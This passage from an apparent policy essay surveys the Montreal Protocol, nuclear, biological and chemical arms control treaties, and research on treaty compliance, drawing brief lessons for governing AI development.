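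A grace period was not enough for China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators and saw no reason to pay more for them. They joined after the 1990 amendments created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Because the Fund pays only that extra cost, donors do not have to finance a country's whole refrigeration industry. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the executive committee that runs the Fund. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects.

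The Fund now also helps countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and don't harm ozone but warm the climate. The Protocol's expert panel estimated that this and the remaining ozone work would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is about half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

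The adjustment procedure may be the most unusual part of the Montreal Protocol. Once the Protocol covers a chemical, members can tighten the limit on it by a two-thirds vote, if majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The decision binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but a country that objects knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

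| Year of decision | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut by half by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | Phase out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Phase out by 1996 |

The original limits would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere, so the treaty's success depended on these later decisions. UN climate conferences work by consensus, and the one in Antalya collapsed in November 2026 over whether to mention fossil fuels (NHPR, *Climate change talks fall apart in final hours over fossil fuels*, 2026).

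### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic hole.

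The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery because it also depends on the weather. The hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 in 2025, according to WMO (2026), but the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring in 2026. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the change to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. It estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) separates recovery from the effects of weather by comparing the pattern of ozone changes across seasons and altitudes with the pattern that models predict from falling levels of CFCs and similar chemicals. It found a match that natural variation was very unlikely to produce.

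The most important comparison is with a world without the treaty. A NASA-led simulation published in 2009 found that about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 if production of CFCs and similar chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Some countries would surely have acted by then even without a treaty, so the simulation probably overstates the Protocol's effect.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to estimates reported by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, should prevent another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported.

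### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in insulating foam. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Emissions had risen by about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production.

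The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned chemical. In 2019 another group of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government increased inspections and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

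Monitoring succeeded in this case, but it took several years, and the scientists could locate the source only because it had stations downwind. Many regions have no stations nearby. At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed building more but failed to agree on terms for the host countries.

Atmospheric measurements show higher emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report, a similar discrepancy that remains unexplained. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes calls for better reporting. The November meeting asked scientists for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

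Ozone-depleting substances can also escape without anyone breaking the treaty, because it exempts those that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that neither assumption held. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be at the 2000 level of use and the assumed 0.5 per cent leakage rate.

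At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. (This date seems to be based on a different measure of recovery than WMO's date of 2040.) Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments tried but failed to agree on feedstocks in November 2025. The feedstock exemption, which looked harmless when the treaty began, is now harder to remove because it protects a large industry.

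### Design and luck

Cooperation was essential to both successes, but so were facts about viruses and chemicals that no negotiator controlled.

| | What people designed | What was luck |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallpox** | Surveillance and containment, donated vaccine, independent certification | No animal host, a visible rash, lasting immunity, a cheap vaccine |
| **Ozone** | Trade restrictions, grace periods, the Fund, adjustments | Few producers, affordable substitutes, a gas that scientists could measure from far away |

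The ozone layer also benefited from luck, because the chemical industry had based its products on chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. If the industry had used bromine, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed everywhere, in every season, before anyone understood the chemistry.

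Smallpox eradication is a weak model for handling technologies that bring danger and opportunity together, because almost nobody gained from the disease. The Americans and Soviets had to share costs and trust each other's vaccine, but neither had to give up anything that might have helped it win the Cold War. The one exception was the Soviet biological weapons programme, which, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head, secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while the Soviet Union was the campaign's largest vaccine donor. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating.

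The ozone case is more relevant, since companies and consumers did benefit from CFCs. But people wanted cold food and insulated buildings, which other chemicals could provide at a modest cost. Some uses of AI have similar substitutes. A narrow system that designs proteins, for example, may bring much of the medical benefit of a general one with less risk of losing control. There is no obvious substitute when a government wants to be ahead of its rival.

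The Montreal Protocol's methods may be easier to copy than the circumstances in which it succeeded. Trade restrictions could work for AI if members of an agreement controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips. An adjustment procedure could help governments keep a limit on training runs up to date without waiting for every parliament to ratify each change. But governments that accepted binding adjustments on refrigerants may be much less willing to let others vote on a technology that affects their military strength.

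Learning only from successes is also risky, because the failures may have had the same features. WHO's malaria campaign had American leadership, a cheap insecticide in DDT and far more money than the smallpox programme. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and WHO gave up on early worldwide eradication in 1969. The polio campaign has used many of the methods developed for smallpox and has cost far more, but it missed its original target of 2000 by more than two decades. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers can't find most of the people who carry the virus. Someone who studied only smallpox might credit diplomacy for its eradication and overlook the visible rash, which mattered just as much because it helped health workers find cases.

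## How far rivals have restrained nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Rival countries have signed treaties limiting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, even though giving up a weapon, unlike giving up CFCs, could leave a country weaker than its rivals.

### A bargain between unequal parties

The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and by 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 aimed to prevent further spread. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means those four and the United States. The table summarises what the nuclear-weapon states and the other parties promised, based on the United Nations' copy of the text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

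| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | Not to give them to anyone or help others make them | Not to make or acquire them |
| **Inspections** | None required | On all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| **Peaceful technology** | To help others develop it | A right to develop it and to take part in exchanges |
| **Disarmament** | To negotiate "in good faith" | The same |

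Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, a commitment that applied at once and that inspectors could check, while the nuclear states promised to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. The states without weapons had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to make the treaty permanent, partly in return for a promised ban on all nuclear tests. The United States signed the test ban in 1996 but never ratified it, and the ban has still not taken effect.

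In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so Article V of the NPT also promised every member the benefits at low cost. The idea proved impractical, and the article has hardly been used.

Help with reactors was worth much more, but it could also help a country build a bomb. India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Some may have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, but it still gave them trained people and equipment.

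### What inspectors counted and what they missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the NPT's inspections, known as safeguards. In their traditional form they work like an audit:

1. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors weigh, sample and count the material. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it between visits.
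4. The IAEA looks for any gap large enough to matter. Its threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is roughly enough for a first bomb.
5. If a government doesn't explain a gap, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find only 392 kg, the missing 8 kg could make a bomb. But a measurement error of 1 per cent on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, so at a plant this large inspectors can't tell theft from error using the accounts alone. They therefore rely heavily on seals and cameras.

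An audit can also miss material that never enters the accounts. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA (1992). Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

Inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council gave them powers that one inspector described as "dream conditions" in recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Other governments supplied intelligence, including analysis of overhead images. In July 1991, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* concludes that the main fault lay in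 the safeguards system rather than in how inspectors had applied it.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement open to governments since 1997. A government that accepts it reports on uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and on factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also take dust samples, which may contain traces of secret work. With these powers, the IAEA can assess whether a country has undeclared material as well as whether declared material has gone missing.

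The Protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can refuse it, although refusing may arouse suspicion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, counted 138 states that had implemented it by December 2021.

Inspections also depend on how other countries treat the state that accepts them. In June 2025 Israel, which is not an NPT member, attacked Iran, and the United States joined in bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) finds that the attacks ended continuous IAEA monitoring in Iran. Other governments may also have concluded from the attacks that accepting inspectors does not protect them.

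### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than fifty years later, nine countries have them. The warhead estimates below are from SIPRI and include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Warheads, January 2026 | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
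| United States | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 60 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Kennedy's warning was partly an argument for a test ban, so judging the NPT against it probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. A better baseline is a US Defense Department memorandum from the same year, which named eight countries that would probably be able to build a bomb within ten years. China, India and Israel later built one, while Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not.

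Four of those five countries were American allies and could expect the United States to defend them. South Korea, another ally, began a secret programme in the early 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. Sweden had no such alliance, but its leaders decided that a bomb would cost too much and might make the country a target. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry when they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, several years before either joined the NPT. North Korea built a bomb despite being poor, which suggests that cost matters less to a determined government.

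The NPT probably made the most difference to governments that would go without a bomb if their neighbours did, because inspections gave them a reason to believe the neighbours were doing the same. A growing sense that nuclear weapons were illegitimate also helped, although its effect is hard to separate from the treaty's. South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs before joining in 1991, but it had built them for protection against Soviet-backed forces in the region, and that threat was disappearing. Its white government also may not have wanted to leave the bombs to its successor.

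### What the superpowers agreed to limit

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because the parties couldn't agree on how to check for them. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which other countries could detect from far away without inspectors. Both superpowers then carried out hundreds more tests underground.

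The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched missiles being destroyed and stayed for years outside one missile plant in each country.

The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors checked what left the gate and could X-ray the containers, so they could tell the missiles apart without touring the production lines. This reduced the conflict Vaynman and Volpe describe between seeing enough to catch cheating and seeing too many secrets. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

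The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by about 83 per cent. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) attributes the decline to a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow. Those agreements explain much of it, but some of the fastest cuts were made without a treaty. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. Both governments wanted to secure Soviet weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking apart.

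### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

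New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than 50 years. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, and President Trump at first called the idea good. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

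Washington wants China in any new treaty. China has refused for years because its arsenal is much smaller. Portal Obronny's Polish analysis *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* points out that freezing the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals would lock in that gap. Openness about its weapons could also show American planners where to aim, much as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. Trump said in November that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. That cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads against China's 620.

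The United States also accuses China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. At a UN event in October 2026, an American official repeated the charge and argued that nobody can verify the 1996 test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about the allegation and the country's growing arsenal.

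The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time running. The immediate dispute was over language criticising Iran, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

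On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They also repeated a 1985 American-Soviet declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war. They set no timetable and proposed no limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's view that the declaration had no ambitious goals. By December, negotiations on limits had not begun, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

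According to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, Russia and the United States still apply several Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, including advance notice of missile launches. But in *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025. The world total still fell because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired weapons. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

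Replacing New START would take time even if all three governments wanted to. IGCC's *Taking a Deep Breath After New START Treaty Expiration* notes that New START took almost a year to negotiate, even with an earlier treaty to build on. Talks among three powers would have no such model. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* calls multilateral nuclear arms control "a completely novel case".

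### One ban without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 190 members and no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

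Inspectors might have had trouble proving what the Soviet Biopreparat programme was for. When American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, they saw large production equipment and a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. SIPRI reports that another attempt to strengthen the Convention ended in procedural deadlock in 2025.

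Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, have to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and also visit private chemical plants. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW removed or destroyed, but its declaration was incomplete, as Iraq's had been for uranium. Investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but no member did so in the treaty's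 first 25 years. In 2025, a new Syrian government promised to help dismantle what remained of the country's chemical weapons programme. Investigators have also confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent on battlefields in Ukraine, although the treaty forbids using such agents as weapons in war, and there are allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

The chemical treaty has the better record, but inspections are only one possible reason. The treaty began after the Cold War, when the main owners of chemical weapons were already planning to destroy most of them. Chemical stockpiles are also easier to check. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample, so destroying a biological stockpile proves little about whether a country could soon have another.

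### When rivals agreed

The circumstances of the main Cold War agreements differed, and so did what each left out.

| Agreement | What had happened beforehand | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | The Cuban Missile Crisis | Underground tests and all existing weapons |
| Long-range missile limits (SALT I), 1972 | The Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers | The number of warheads on each missile |
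| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 | Any means of checking |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides had placed new missiles in Europe | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The Cold War had ended | Tear gas for use by police |

Fear led the United States and the Soviet Union to quick agreements in 1963, but these required little sacrifice. The hotline required almost none, and the test ban let both powers keep improving their bombs. A crisis also doesn't always push governments towards agreement. When Russia invaded Ukraine and made open nuclear threats, the United States responded by breaking off talks on nuclear stability. Public alarm over radioactive fallout had also been building for years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis may get too much credit for the test ban.

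Rivals seem to find it easier to limit their weapons when they are roughly equal, because neither has to accept permanent inferiority. *The Potential Extension of New START*, from the Hungarian research institute HIIA, counts seven treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1972 that fixed each side's long-range missiles and bombers at about their existing level. Russia and the United States are still roughly equal, yet their last treaty has expired. A third country can upset this balance, because each side has to consider China's arsenal as well as the other's.

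### Do states give up only what they do not want?

A sceptic could say that these treaties banned only weapons that states had little desire for. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this view well. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme three years before the treaty, because germs were unreliable on a battlefield and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and kept them. Some current proposals would also require little. ECFR suggests that China might accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to exceed anyway.

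The INF Treaty is harder to explain this way. The SS-20 was a modern weapon that the Soviet Union had spent heavily to deploy. But NATO had responded by deploying American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev came to see this as a bad exchange. The Soviet Union gave up a useful weapon to remove a greater threat. Supporters of negotiating from strength can fairly cite this case, although the same deployments had helped bring on the war scare of 1983.

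Ukraine gave up even more, transferring to Russia by 1996 the roughly 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads it had inherited, in return for money, reactor fuel and promises to respect its borders. Ukraine didn't control the launch codes, so the warheads were worth less to it than their number suggests. Russia broke its promise in 2014, and governments considering whether to trade away a source of power now have this example of a commitment problem.

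How much a state wants a weapon also depends on whether its rivals have one. If West Germany had built a bomb, Poland and Italy would have had stronger reasons to want their own. A treaty that keeps the first country from starting a weapons program may therefore reduce demand among the others, and decades later it will look as if they never wanted the weapon.

### Uranium, germs and software

The nuclear, biological and chemical treaties were written for weapons that governments controlled, but private companies lead the development of AI. The chemical treaty suggests that private ownership is manageable. Its inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial plants, and chemical companies helped to design rules that protected their trade secrets. But the companies making fertiliser and plastics weren't close to making the most powerful weapons in the world. A government that sees its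 AI companies as a source of national power may not want thorough inspections.

Copying is a more serious problem. Nuclear safeguards rely on stolen plutonium leaving a gap in the accounts. A thief could copy a trained AI model's files and leave the originals in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. Designs for nuclear equipment can also be copied, but the buyer still has to make the nuclear material. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network in the 1990s, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned the effort in 2003. A stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief loaded it onto suitable computers.

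Trained models are easy to copy, which makes them more like pathogens than bombs, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for controlling them. Checks on the chips used to train new models could borrow more from nuclear safeguards, because chips are harder to copy than files, but they would do little about a dangerous model that had already spread.

NPT members could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear electricity, because power stations can run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb. Limits on the largest AI training runs would preserve much less of AI's benefit.

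Nuclear treaties can also survive some failures. Four countries outside the NPT have nuclear weapons today, and deterrence has so far helped keep all four from using them. Threats of retaliation would not restrain an AI system that nobody controls.

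## What makes international agreements change behaviour

Governments keep most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments rarely cheat on purpose, and usually break a rule because it is unclear, they lack the means to carry it out, or conditions have changed. They concluded that compliance depends more on advice, money and openness than on punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states may comply because most treaties require so little of them.

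Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Effectiveness is how far the agreement changes behaviour or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a country would have cut its pollution by 20 per cent without a treaty. If the treaty requires a 20 per cent cut, the country complies, but the treaty has not reduced pollution any further. If the treaty requires 50 per cent and the country manages 40, it has not complied, but it has cut pollution by twice as much as it would have without the treaty.

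### Why demanding agreements need stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. They compare the optimists to a school official who counts few wrong notes at concerts and decides that orchestras don't need to rehearse, without noticing that the orchestras now play easier music. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, allowed American and Soviet nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides already planned.

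Deeper agreements need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the model that Downs and colleagues use, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each can respond to cheating by suspending the agreement. Suspending it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. If the cut is larger than about 37 per cent, even a permanent suspension is not enough.

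World trade rules developed roughly as this model predicts. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers and founded the World Trade Organization, they removed this veto, and a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. That system broke down in December 2019, when the appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing.

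From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 they agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. But officials can also check a tank much more easily than a discharge on the open sea, so the penalty doesn't fully explain the improvement.

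Some deep agreements have no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but give them less weight because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without them. That is fair, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample, since deep agreements often follow a political upheaval. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. Governments know much less about how to bring about such changes deliberately.

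### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how effective treaties are in general. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". They screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82 reported enough detail to combine. Those 82 studies provided 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

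| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance treaties | Consistently had the intended effects |
| Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties | No significant effect in the intended direction |
| Enforcement mechanisms in those five fields | Associated with greater effectiveness |
| Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms in those five fields | Not associated with greater effectiveness |
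| Size of the negotiating forum | Effects seemed to shrink as forums grew |
| Stage at which researchers measured the effect | Largest at signing, much smaller at ratification, none when the treaty took effect |

Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, defined an enforcement mechanism in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as one that lets a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific consequence. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism. GATT had two of the largest beneficial effects on social and civil liberties, reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for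 diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for breaking them.

Trade may be different because countries can respond to a breach with tariffs of their own. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that they have no such option when a country mistreats its own citizens. Disarmament differs from both because every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies, which the article gives as the reason disarmament treaties need independent inspection.

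### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A treaty may have had an effect even if studies did not measure one. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. They converted results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. This lets them combine results on child labour and trade flows, but a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data in a study as well as the size of the effect.

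A treaty that everyone joins is especially hard to evaluate. Many studies compare members with non-members, but the ozone treaty has no non-members left, and when it did, its trade restrictions affected them too. Treaties meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to evaluate. Comparing annual figures could not show whether the hotline between Washington and Moscow prevented a nuclear war.

Selection is the main problem with the finding on enforcement. Governments choose which treaties to write and join, so those that accept penalties may already have intended to comply. The timing of the effects adds to this doubt, because the studies found the largest effects at signing, while penalties normally become available only after a treaty takes effect. Governments might be changing their behaviour in anticipation of penalties, or those that already intended to comply might be both agreeing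 to penalties and changing their behaviour early.

The researchers planned the comparison before they had the results, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a striking pattern. The published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as a possible form of enforcement, but the finished study used a narrower definition of enforcement.

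Research on the Kyoto Protocol shows how hard it is to measure the effect of even one treaty. The 1997 agreement required mostly rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The UN later reported a fall of 22 per cent in the countries with targets. Part of this came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries, much of it before the Protocol existed. Two studies that Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) review in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* estimate that Kyoto itself cut emissions by about 7 per cent, while another, covering 12 European Union countries, found no effect.

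Nguyen and colleagues' own analysis accounts for countries ratifying in different years. They find that ratifying the Kyoto Protocol reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but that the effect of its 2012 extension is unclear. However, most countries that ratified had no binding target, so it is hard to say why ratification would have changed their emissions. The study also describes every country in its data as having ratified Kyoto, including the United States, which never did.

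### Depth against participation

Barrett argues that treaties to supply global public goods tend either to have few members or to require little of them, because countries are more tempted to free-ride when a treaty requires more.

Harstad (2024) gives a simple version of this result in *On International Cooperation*. Suppose each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and cutting x units costs it x²/2. If three countries form a treaty and take full account of each other's benefits, each cuts 2 units. Each member receives 4 from the others' cuts and spends 2 on its own, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the remaining two cut 1 unit each, so the leaver also gets 2 and has no reason to leave. With four members, each cuts 3 units and has a net gain of 4.5, but a country that left would get 6 because the other three would still cut 2 units each. The treaty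 therefore can't grow beyond three members.

A stable treaty can have more members if they agree to be less ambitious. Let w be the weight that members give to one another's benefits when they set their cuts. The largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/w members. The table applies this formula to a world of 21 identical countries.

| Weight on other members' benefits | Members | Cut by each | Total cut | Net gain to each member |
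|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (w = 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| One tenth (w = 0.1) | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |
| Full, if nobody could leave | 21 | 20 | 420 | 200 |

Each member makes the same cut in all three stable treaties, because the larger number of members who benefit offsets the lower weight given to each. The broadest treaty is therefore the best that countries can sustain, though it achieves only a tenth of the ideal total. That may be worthwhile if harm falls steadily as countries cut more, but a total cut of 42 isn't enough if avoiding a catastrophe takes 100.

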